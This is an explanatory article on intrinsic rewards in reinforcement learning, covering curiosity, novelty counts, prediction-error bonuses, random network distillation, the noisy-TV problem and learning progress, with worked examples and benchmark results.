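# Curiosity, empowerment and other rewards that AI agents generate for themselves

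## What does it mean for an agent to reward itself?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In most applications, someone decides in advance what to reward, such as scoring points in a video game or moving a robot hand closer to a cup. Researchers have also built agents that calculate reward from their own experience. Such an agent may receive reward for reaching a place it has rarely visited, getting better at predicting what happens next, or having a lot of influence over what it will observe. This is usually called intrinsic motivation or, more loosely, artificial curiosity.

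The idea is fairly old. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) mentions AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that searched for mathematical concepts using hand-written rules about what counts as interesting. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber published methods for producing curiosity with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most later work descends from Schmidhuber's approach, so ordinary reinforcement learning needs explaining first.

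### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is the information about its situation that it can act on. It takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a new state and a single number, the reward signal. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, usually written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning means changing the policy so that the rewards get larger over time.

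"Over time" needs a definition, because an action that pays now may cost a great deal later. The standard one is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, typically a little below 1. A reward of 10 that is twenty steps away adds about 1.2 to the return if γ is 0.9 and about 8.2 if γ is 0.99, so an agent with the higher γ will take a much longer detour to get it.

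Barto calls the source of the reward signal a critic rather than a teacher because it only gives a score and doesn't tell the agent what it should have done. This makes learning slow when most scores are zero, as in a game that gives a reward only at the end. Many algorithms address this by learning to predict the return, so that an action that raises the prediction counts as a success immediately.

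An agent that wanders at random without finding any reward has nothing to learn from, so prediction can't help it. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, report that modern agents mostly fail when rewards are rare in the environment. This is the main practical reason engineers became interested in curiosity.

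### Doing something for its own sake

The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whose definitions most of the computing literature repeats, call a motivation extrinsic when a person does something to get a separate outcome, and intrinsic when the person does it because the activity itself is satisfying. A student who works through maths problems because she finds them interesting is intrinsically motivated, while a classmate who does them for the grade is extrinsically motivated.

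Psychologists needed this distinction because an older theory had failed. In the 1940s Clark Hull held that all behaviour stems from bodily deficits such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that animals are rewarded when a deficit shrinks. *On what motivates us*, a review of the psychology, describes two findings that conflict with this theory. Hungry rats put up with electric shocks to explore somewhere new, and rhesus monkeys worked at a mechanical puzzle with no outside reward.

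Most psychologists rejected one possible defense of Hull's theory, which was that exploring had become appealing because it had led to food in the past, much as money becomes appealing because of what it buys. Barto gives two reasons. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to form such an association. And an appeal learned this way fades unless the real reward sometimes follows, whereas the appeal of exploring does not fade. Adding a "curiosity drive" to Hull's list did not help much either. In 1959 Robert White pointed out that exploration does not correct a deficit in the tissues and has no moment of satisfaction comparable to a meal. An exploring animal also seeks more novelty, when under Hull's theory it should be trying to get rid of the urge.

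That history matters for machines because it shows that a reward can arise inside an agent without being intrinsic. A learned prediction of return, for example, arises inside the agent and works as a reward, but all its value comes from the reward it predicts. Engineers use "intrinsic reward" to mean a primary reward, one that has value in its own right alongside the game score.

### The critic can sit inside the robot

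One could object that the phrase "rewards itself" is a mistake. In the loop described above, the reward signal reaches the agent from its environment through a separate channel, so every reward would seem to be extrinsic.

Barto thinks the objection misreads the word "environment". The agent in the diagram is only the component that learns from reward, not a whole animal or robot. Its environment is everything outside that component, including the rest of the robot. The battery gauge and the memory are therefore part of the environment, and so is the critic, which Barto compares to the brain's reward system. He borrows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between a reward, which is an object or event that brings us back for more, and a reward signal, which certain neurons produce in response. A pat on the head, for example, comes from outside, but the brain produces the signal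 that makes it worth having.

In this view, every reward signal originates inside the organism. Some signals have an outside trigger, like the pat. Others need both an outside trigger and an inner condition, as when a thirsty animal drinks, and some need only an inner event, such as recalling a memory. The robot's beliefs, its current policy and its world model (the part that predicts what it will observe next) also lie outside the learning component, so the critic can use any of them as input. For instance, it can compare the world model's prediction with the camera image and give a reward based on the size of the mismatch. The learning algorithm doesn't have to change. Schmidhuber had already pointed out in 1991 that the machinery that learns to reach ordinary goals also works for curiosity.

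A robot can be said to reward itself, but the learning component inside it does not set its own reward, and Barto notes that this component cannot fully control where the reward comes from. A curious agent differs from one that pursues a score in the formula its critic uses to compute reward.

### Hunger, which is internal and extrinsic

If every reward signal arises inside the organism, "intrinsic" must mean something other than "internal", though people often confuse the two. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) classifies the computational approaches, and the pair's follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, states, "Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal."

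An example from the literature is a child doing homework. If he does it to avoid being punished by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic, because he is working for a separate outcome. If he does it for fun, his motivation is internal and intrinsic. The example includes no motivation that is both external and intrinsic, and it is hard to see what that could be.

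Motivation can come from inside an agent without being intrinsic, as hunger shows. Hunger arises in the body and changes what an animal does without any outside prompting. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by S. O. Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the same rats were well fed, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to learn that the food had become less enjoyable. But a hungry animal looks for food in order to be fed, and evolution fixed that outcome in advance, so Aubret and colleagues class hunger as internal but extrinsic. The same goes for a robot that receives reward for keeping its battery above 20 per cent, because the gauge is inside the robot but a designer chose charge as the goal.

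Researchers have proposed several tests for distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. All of them classify hunger as extrinsic, but they differ on other cases.

Oudeyer and Kaplan base their definition of intrinsic motivation on the work of Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity in the 1950s and 1960s. They call a motivation intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what the information is about. If someone swapped the wires of a robot's sensors, a reward for surprise would still work, because a surprising temperature counts as much as a surprising colour, but a reward for a full battery would now track the wrong quantity.

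According to *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, Gianluca Baldassarre distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivations by what the organism is monitoring. Extrinsic motivations track the needs of the visceral body, while intrinsic ones track the level of skill and knowledge in the brain. This works well for mammals, but a program playing a video game has no viscera, so its score would be neither extrinsic nor intrinsic.

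*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) offers the most formal test. A reward is extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy. Sugar in the mouth is therefore extrinsic, and so is an electric current delivered directly to the nucleus accumbens, even though that is a reward centre deep in the brain. The paper's example of an intrinsic reward is −log π(a|s), which is larger the less often the agent chooses the action. With base-2 logarithms, an action the agent chooses half the time gets a reward of 1, and an action it chooses one time in sixteen gets 4. If the rare action becomes a habit, its reward drops, though nothing outside the agent has changed.

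This criterion is simple, but perhaps too simple. Read strictly, it excludes a bonus for visiting places the agent has seldom been, because that bonus depends on the agent's history and not on its present action probabilities. Yet few people in the field would call the bonus extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues have a looser condition, that an extrinsic reward does not depend on the agent's previous experience. Picking up the key in a game earns the same reward the first time and the thousandth, whereas a novelty bonus changes with repeated visits. This seems the most useful test for artificial agents, and it still classes the battery reward as extrinsic, because the same charge earns the same reward however often the robot has been there before.

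Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Barto, Singh and Lewis's *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* argues for a continuum. Eating contributes to an animal's evolutionary success directly and soon, while play contributes through a long and uncertain chain of causes. On this view, we call a reward intrinsic when the chain is too long for us to trace to its end. If this view is right, curiosity and hunger have the same kind of origin and differ in degree, and calling a reward "intrinsic" doesn't settle what it is ultimately for. The distinction is still useful, and Barto is content with the psychologists' definition for most purposes.

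### Mixing the two

Few engineers want a robot that is only curious. The usual practice is to add the two kinds of reward at every step:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β (beta) sets the weight of the curiosity reward. When β is zero, the agent pursues only the extrinsic reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the extrinsic term, the agent has only its curiosity reward and no externally set task.

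The agent's behavior depends heavily on β, the weight on the intrinsic reward. Suppose a game gives 1 point for a key that takes 500 steps to reach, and wandering through unfamiliar rooms yields an intrinsic reward of 0.02 a step. Ignoring discounting, 500 steps of wandering add up to 10. With β at 1, the wandering is worth ten keys, and the agent may never fetch the key unless it lies on an interesting route. With β at 0.01, the wandering is worth a tenth of a key, just enough to keep the agent moving while it has found nothing better. The right value depends on the sizes of both rewards, and the intrinsic one keeps changing as the agent learns.

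### Measuring in bits

Many intrinsic rewards use two quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x, and p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no answer is enough to tell how it landed. A coin that comes up heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. A choice among four equally likely directions has an entropy of 2 bits, or two yes-or-no answers. Averaging the formula above, −log π(a|s), over the actions an agent takes in a given state gives the entropy of its policy in that state.

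Mutual information measures how much one variable tells you about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus whatever uncertainty is left once you know Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

A robot in an open field picks north, south, east or west at random, then observes which way it has moved. Before the choice is known, the observation has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between choice and observation is also 2 bits. On ice, the robot slides off in a random direction half the time. The observation still has an entropy of 2 bits, but knowing the choice now leaves about 1.55 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information falls to about 0.45 bits. If the robot instead watches somebody else toss a coin, the observation has 1 bit of entropy and no mutual information with the robot's choice.

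Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what it will observe. It is based on the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations. An agent rewarded for this mutual information would leave a patch of slippery ice for a field, where it has more control over its movement. An agent rewarded for varied observations would have no reason to leave if the ice and the field offered equal variety.

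### An ant without a task

Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare two rewards in a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. When the Ant is rewarded for speed to the right, its behaviour narrows as it learns, until it only runs to the right. When it is rewarded for the variety of its own actions and movements, it walks, turns, spins and jumps. A trial ends if the Ant's torso touches the ground, which prevents any further variety, so the second reward also favours staying on its feet.

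Nobody gave the second Ant a reward for staying upright, yet it does, so it is natural to say that it wants to. But people wrote the formula that leads to this behaviour, and a thermostat also keeps a room at a set temperature without caring how warm the room is. Does a reward that an agent computes from its own experience make anything matter to the agent itself, and not only to its designer or an observer?

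Whatever the answer, there is also a practical worry about predicting what the agent will do. Anyone who has read the first Ant's reward function can say roughly what it will end up doing. They can't do the same from the second Ant's formula, which is meant to produce varied behavior. Barto granted that intrinsically motivated robots call to mind the warnings of science fiction. He answered that society already depends on systems that run themselves with too little competence, such as the power grid, and that carefully crafted intrinsic motivations might make them more competent. That may be right, but it is unclear what such a system would become competent at if nobody has specified its task, and a designer who leaves that choice to the agent may lose some control over what it does.

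## How does an agent reward itself for novelty and surprise?

The simplest way to reward novelty is to keep count. The agent has a table with one entry for each state, and it adds 1 to the entry whenever it visits that state. Its intrinsic reward is

bonus = β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth. It never reaches zero, but after enough visits almost any other state gives a larger bonus, so the agent moves on.

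The square root comes from statistics. The likely error in an average estimated from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. An agent learning what its actions lead to in a given state is also estimating from samples, so the bonus roughly tracks how unsure it should still be. A bonus of β/N shrinks faster, to only β/100 by the hundredth visit, and the agent explores too little. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus of β/N or less can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

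### Counting screens that never repeat

A table of counts works in a small maze. In a video game, though, the state is an image of thousands of pixels, and moving one enemy by a single pixel makes it a different image. Almost every screen the agent meets would have a count of zero, so the agent couldn't use the counts to tell which screens are really unfamiliar.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate they call a pseudo-count. It relies on a density model, a program that learns from the screens the agent has seen and assigns a probability to any screen. When the agent meets a screen, the density model computes the screen's probability, ρ, trains on the screen once, and then computes a new probability, ρ′. The probability rises a lot if the screen is unlike anything before it, but hardly changes if the model has already trained on many similar screens.

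To turn the two probabilities into a count, the method looks for a number of visits, N̂, and a total, n̂, that would have produced them:

ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving these equations gives N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). Suppose the model initially gives a screen a probability of 0.01. If seeing the screen once raises this to 0.0199, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it raises the probability only to 0.0109, the pseudo-count is about 11, and the bonus is less than a third as large.

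Bellemare and colleagues tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero when the chicken first reached the far side, and it stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, where the chicken spent far more time. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, which by the end were about 140,000 visits to the start and 1,285 to the far side. An error of scale does little harm, because adjusting β can correct it, but the ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong.

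Information gain measures how far an observation shifts a model's beliefs. For a certain class of density models, Bellemare and colleagues proved that it is never more than 1/N̂ nats, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. A screen with a pseudo-count of 100 can therefore shift those beliefs by at most about 0.014 bits. So a reward for rarity also steers the agent away from screens from which the density model has little left to learn.

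The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Points are so rare that most published agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently reached 6,600 points after 100 million. The benefit across other games was smaller. When Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to another learning algorithm and ran it on 60 Atari games, the agent failed to do much better than random play in 10 games, down from 15 without the bonus. Their density model was fairly crude, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explored replacing it with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images.

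### Rewarding wrong predictions

A novelty reward based only on visit counts doesn't reflect what the agent could have predicted. If a building has ten identical corridors, the agent gets as much reward for first entering the tenth as it got for first entering the first, even though it could have predicted everything in the tenth. An agent that rewards itself for surprise would get little reward there.

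This reward needs a world model. Before the agent moves, its world model takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts the next observation. The agent acts, sees what happens, and receives a reward equal to the prediction error:

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

The double bars mean subtracting the two lists of numbers entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. The world model then trains on what happened to improve its later predictions.

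Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent for its world model's prediction errors. The policy learns to seek out situations that the world model predicts badly, and the world model learns to predict them better. As the errors shrink, so does the reward, and the agent turns to something it still predicts badly, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

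Rewarding an agent for prediction error is harder when it observes images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict the position of every leaf, so its error in predicting pixels stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted an agent that ignores the leaves but is curious about its own movements and about things that could affect it, such as a car driven by someone else that might hit it.

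The Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts learned features instead of pixels. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, the features. An inverse model uses the features of two successive images to predict which action the agent took between them. The two train together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps with that prediction. The position of a wall helps because the wall shifts in the image when the agent turns. The leaves don't help, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep them.

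A forward model then takes the current features and the action and predicts the features of the next image. Its error is the reward:

reward = (η/2) ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

Here φ is the features of the next image, φ̂ is the predicted features, and η sets the scale. Apart from the scale, this is the earlier formula with features in place of pixels.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built in the game *Doom*. The agent received 1 point for finding a vest and nothing for anything else, and each attempt ended after 2,100 steps. The best route from the most distant starting room took about 350 steps. Neither an agent without curiosity nor one curious about pixels reached the vest from there. The agent with the module got a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, presumably two out of three, since the experimenters ran each method three times.

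Both curious agents learned the task when they started in a room 270 steps from the goal. The experimenters then replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise. The agent with the module still got a perfect score, while the agent that predicted pixels did much worse. This is fairly direct evidence that the learned features filter out irrelevant change, at least when the agent can't influence it.

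An agent with the same module played *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. It crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees little of the game. It stopped making progress near a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

This kind of agent can get worse with training when a similar obstacle keeps it from reaching anything new. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, but only 98 after further training there. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a hard point and could already predict everything before it, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly deteriorated.

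### Playing without a score

Results from *Super Mario Bros.* might not carry over to other games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two physics simulations and two mazes. They used the game scores to measure how well the agents played, but never gave them to the agents as rewards.

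They also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm. Normally the return includes no rewards after game over, which can reveal a lot about the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score well if it gets 1 point for every step it stays alive. Without the end-of-game signal, dying only sends the agent back to the start. The curious agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict what happened there.

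Scores rose during training in most of the individual games that the study plots. Agents that used features from an inverse model beat random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents that used features from a network with random, untrained weights did so in 70 per cent. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere.

Random features work surprisingly well given that they are never trained, and one likely reason is that they stay fixed. Learned features shift during training, so the forward model has to keep adjusting to them. They can also leave out something important. For example, an encoder trained to guess which action the agent took may ignore the other driver's car, because the car doesn't help with that guess. However, learned features carried over better than random ones to a new Mario level with different colours.

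An agent training on 2,048 copies of *Mario* at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

Random play is an easy baseline to beat, however. Curiosity helped with the score only in games where satisfying it also happened to earn points. In some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score, but in others, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they did badly, and a curious agent can do even worse than a random one.

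Surprise and progress may often coincide in games because of how people design them. Designers keep players interested by putting new rooms and enemies behind each obstacle, and they send players who fail back to familiar ground. In *Breakout*, hitting more bricks earns more points and also leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. An agent that looks only for surprises will therefore tend to make progress. Burda and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and it limits what their result can show about other settings. A robot packing boxes in a warehouse should produce the same result every time, so a reward for surprise would draw it away from the job.

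### The noisy-TV problem

A more basic flaw in rewarding prediction error is that an agent can keep earning reward by watching something random. Suppose a room contains a screen that shows a 0 or a 1 at random at every step. The world model's best guess is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whichever digit appears, so the squared error is always 0.25. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would raise the average squared error to 0.5. More training can't reduce the error below 0.25, so the agent receives a reward of 0.25 per step for as long as it watches.

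Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it visits a corridor, and the reward halves on each later visit. By the fourth visit the reward is 0.125, and the agent earns twice as much by watching the screen. Once it has run out of new corridors, it will stay in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) already recognised the flaw in the earlier proposal and suggested rewarding improvement in predictions instead. Counting visits doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A screen with 100 random black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so the agent would almost never see the same one twice, and a table of counts would treat almost every picture as a first visit.

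The Intrinsic Curiosity Module worked despite white noise in *Doom*, but the noise was unrelated to the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues tested a harder case in their study of play without scores. They started with a maze where an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while a curious one usually learned to reach it every time. Then they added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel.

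Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-model features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The inverse model probably failed to filter out the television because the agent now controlled it. A change of picture shows that the agent has just switched channels, so encoding the picture helps the model identify the agent's action.

Burda and colleagues had to build this maze because they had not noticed the problem in ordinary games. It soon turned up in one.

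### Predicting a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, published later in 2018 by an overlapping team (Burda, Edwards and colleagues), gives four reasons why a prediction can fail: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training did not find the best answer. Only the first is a sign of novelty, so the team looked for a prediction problem that had no randomness and that a network could in principle solve.

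Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network gets random weights at the start and never changes. Given a screen, it produces a list of numbers that have no particular meaning but are always the same for that screen. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent meets and learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs:

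reward = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

Here x is the screen the agent has just seen. The reward is small on familiar screens, where the predictor comes close to the target, and larger on unfamiliar ones, where the predictor is usually further off.

The random screen shows why this helps. Suppose the target network outputs 0.3 when the screen shows a 0 and 0.8 when it shows a 1. The predictor receives the digit as input, so it only has to learn these two outputs and doesn't have to predict which digit will come next. Once it has learned them, the screen gives no more reward. On a large screen full of static, however, no picture repeats, so the reward fades only if the predictor can generalise from the static it was trained on to new static.

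Too much generalisation would also be a problem. If the predictor became a perfect copy of the target, it would match the target's output even on screens the agent had never seen, and nothing would count as new. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on that other digit fell as the number of examples rose, as a measure of novelty should.

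They then returned to *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent played 128 copies of the game at once, for almost 2 billion frames in most experiments. The game occasionally repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Without any reward from the game, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21.

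In the main experiments, the agent also received the game score as a reward and estimated the two returns separately. The return from the score stopped at game over, but the return from novelty carried on into the next game. For example, a player might try a difficult jump to reach a secret room. If she fails, she has to spend time getting back there, but she can still discover new things in the next game. If the return from novelty stopped at game over, the agent would be too cautious about such jumps. If the return from the score carried on, the agent could learn to collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

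The table gives average scores at the end of training in six games with rare rewards. "Surprise" is an agent that predicts the random features of the next screen, and "best earlier" is the highest previous result that the paper lists.

| Game | Random network distillation | Surprise | No bonus | Best earlier | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
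| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The result for *Montezuma's Revenge* made the method famous. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, its agent was the first to beat the average human at the game without watching demonstrations or reading the game's memory. One run scored 17,500, visiting all 24 rooms and passing the first level once. The results for the other games were less impressive. In *Gravitar*, an agent without any bonus also beat the average human, and in *Pitfall!*, no agent found any points.

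The surprise agent did worse at *Montezuma's Revenge* than an agent with no bonus. By the end of training, it was going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action, so the agent could not predict whether one more step near the doorway would take it through. This made the doorway unpredictable, like the random screen, and the agent kept returning to it.

Random network distillation handles long plans poorly. To finish the first level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors closed, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The agent rarely did this. It explored the results of its next few moves well. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing near moving skulls and other hazards.

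### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards compared

These methods are hard to rank from the original papers because the researchers used different learning algorithms and tests. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) put 24 intrinsic rewards into the same agent, DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains its policy largely on experience that the world model generates.

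Keller and colleagues sorted the rewards into three families. Curiosity rewards, such as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation, depend on the errors or uncertainty of a predictive model. Entropy rewards favour states unlike those the agent has visited often, and competency rewards, such as empowerment, favour behaviour with reliably distinguishable results. They also varied how the world model learned to represent observations. One version learned by reconstructing the observation, and two others learned without reconstruction.

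Each agent first explored under its intrinsic reward, and then a new policy learned a specific task inside the resulting world model, before any practice aimed at the task. The agents were judged by how well this policy performed rather than by how much they had explored, because a policy trained in a good world model should do well.

The main tests were 25 tasks of controlling simulated bodies and *Craftax Classic*, a game of gathering materials and making tools. Agents explored for 1 million steps before being tested on the control tasks and 5 million before *Craftax*. On the control tasks, many of the intrinsic rewards led to scores as high as those of an agent trained on the task itself. In *Craftax*, the best intrinsic reward led to 51 per cent of such an agent's score.

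Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, especially when the world model learned by reconstruction. Across nine settings, plain prediction error in the world model's own features gave an average gain of 17.7 per cent, while the more elaborate Intrinsic Curiosity Module gave 12.8 per cent. Perhaps a good world model already provides useful features, leaving the module's separate encoder little to add.

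Random network distillation measures lifelong novelty, meaning how unfamiliar something is compared with everything the agent has ever seen. A 2020 method called Never Give Up improved on this by multiplying lifelong novelty by episodic novelty, which is high when a state differs from those the agent has met recently. Suppose a room has a lifelong novelty of 3. If its episodic novelty is 0.9 when the agent arrives, the reward is 2.7. If the agent stays and the episodic novelty drops to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.3, even though the lifelong novelty is still 3. This pushes the agent to keep moving within an episode.

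Adding episodic novelty, as Never Give Up does, modestly raised the average gain from 20.1 to 23.8 per cent. An entropy method called Proto-RL averaged 25.8 per cent. No single reward was best everywhere; the results depended on the environment, on whether the agent saw images or the positions of its own joints, and on how its world model learned.

The combination made the most difference in *Craftax*, where the agent had to work from images and many achievements build on earlier ones. After exploring with Never Give Up and then practising the task for 500,000 steps, the agent scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice, and needed about 3.1 million steps to match the first agent. Keller and colleagues think tracking novelty over two timescales gives the agent a kind of memory that its world model lacks.

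The comparison excludes the 5 million steps of exploration that came first. With those included, the curious agent needed 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.1 million. Exploring first makes sense when practice at the task is hard to arrange and exploration is easy, or when the same world model will be used for several tasks.

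## How can reward track learning instead of surprise?

Schmidhuber's answer to the noisy-TV problem was to reward an agent for improving its predictions. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, concedes that his first curious agents had relied on an optimistic assumption, namely that the world model will improve wherever its error is high. Researchers now call the improvement itself learning progress, and the simplest way to calculate it is to subtract the present error from an earlier one:

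learning progress = earlier error − present error

Suppose an agent can practise something it has already mastered, something random, or something it can still learn. The table gives its average prediction error before and after an hour of each.

| Activity | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

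If the reward is prediction error, the random activity gives the highest reward both before and after practice. Rewarding learning progress instead gives the agent 0.08 for the learnable activity and nothing for the others. A second hour of the learnable activity might lower the error from 0.12 to 0.09, for a reward of 0.03, and a third hour might barely lower it. By then the agent will do better to look for something else to learn.

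An agent like this can get bored for two opposite reasons. Schmidhuber compares an agent sitting in the dark, which can soon predict everything it sees, with one sitting in front of white noise, which can predict nothing. Neither is getting better at predicting, so neither receives a reward.

His 1991 system used a second network to predict how much the world model would change in the long term, and rewarded the agent in proportion to that prediction. White noise kept giving the world model very different targets, but these didn't move it in any consistent direction over time, so the second network could learn to predict little change from watching noise.

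### Saving bits

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A model that gives an observation a probability of p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make for a shorter record. Suppose an agent has made 100 observations and its model gave each of them a probability of 0.5. Storing them takes 100 bits. If the agent then discovers a pattern that raises each probability to 0.9, the same observations take only about 15 bits. The agent has saved 85 bits, and that saving is its reward:

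compression progress = bits needed by the old model − bits needed by the new model

This leaves out the size of the model, and a model could shrink the record simply by memorising it. Schmidhuber's own measure avoids the problem by counting the length of the whole program that reproduces the agent's history. His favourite example of a good program is Newton's law of gravity, which is short but greatly compresses any record of falling apples.

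What counts as random then depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a learner that only tracks how often each digit follows the others. A learner that searches through possible programs could in principle find a short one that produces them all. The first learner would earn as little reward from π as from white noise, while the second might earn a lot, at least until it had found the program.

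Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains why people enjoy music, jokes and pure mathematics. This is a much bigger claim, and in 2008 experiments to test it directly had only been suggested. They would ask people how rewarding they find a pattern while they are learning to predict it.

The old and new models have to be tested on the same data, and that data should include more than the latest observation. Otherwise, the agent could still be rewarded for watching noise. Suppose it watches a screen showing random 0s and 1s, and its model guesses 0.5 every time. The screen shows a 1, and training on it moves the guess to 0.6. On that digit, the squared error has dropped from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress of 0.09. But over a longer history, half of the digits are 0s, on which the error has risen from 0.25 to 0.36. The average error is now 0.26, so the model has become slightly worse.

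Testing both models on everything the agent has seen prevents this, but it takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber suggested running the tests alongside the agent and giving the reward whenever they finish. The reward may then arrive many steps after the actions that led to it, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which actions those were.

### Information gain

Another way to measure learning is by how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lever opens a door. It pulls the lever and the door opens. It also tosses a coin it knows to be fair, and the coin lands heads. The agent gave both outcomes a 50 per cent chance, so they were equally surprising. But it has learned that the lever opens the door, while its beliefs about the coin haven't changed.

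Information gain captures the difference. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's new beliefs and its old ones:

information gain = Σ new(θ) log₂ [new(θ) / old(θ)]

The sum runs over every hypothesis θ about how the world works, and old(θ) and new(θ) are the probabilities the agent gives θ before and after the observation. For the lever, the probability of the correct hypothesis goes from 0.5 to 1, so the gain is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The agent gains nothing more by pulling the lever again, and it gains nothing from any number of coin tosses.

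With only two hypotheses, this is easy to calculate. But a neural network has thousands of weights or more, and each possible setting of them is a separate hypothesis. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) made the calculation practical by approximating the agent's beliefs. Its world model has a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number, and a wide curve means the agent is unsure what the weight should be. A new observation shifts and narrows the curves, and a fairly simple formula gives the divergence between the old curves and the new ones. The agent receives this divergence as a bonus added to any extrinsic reward.

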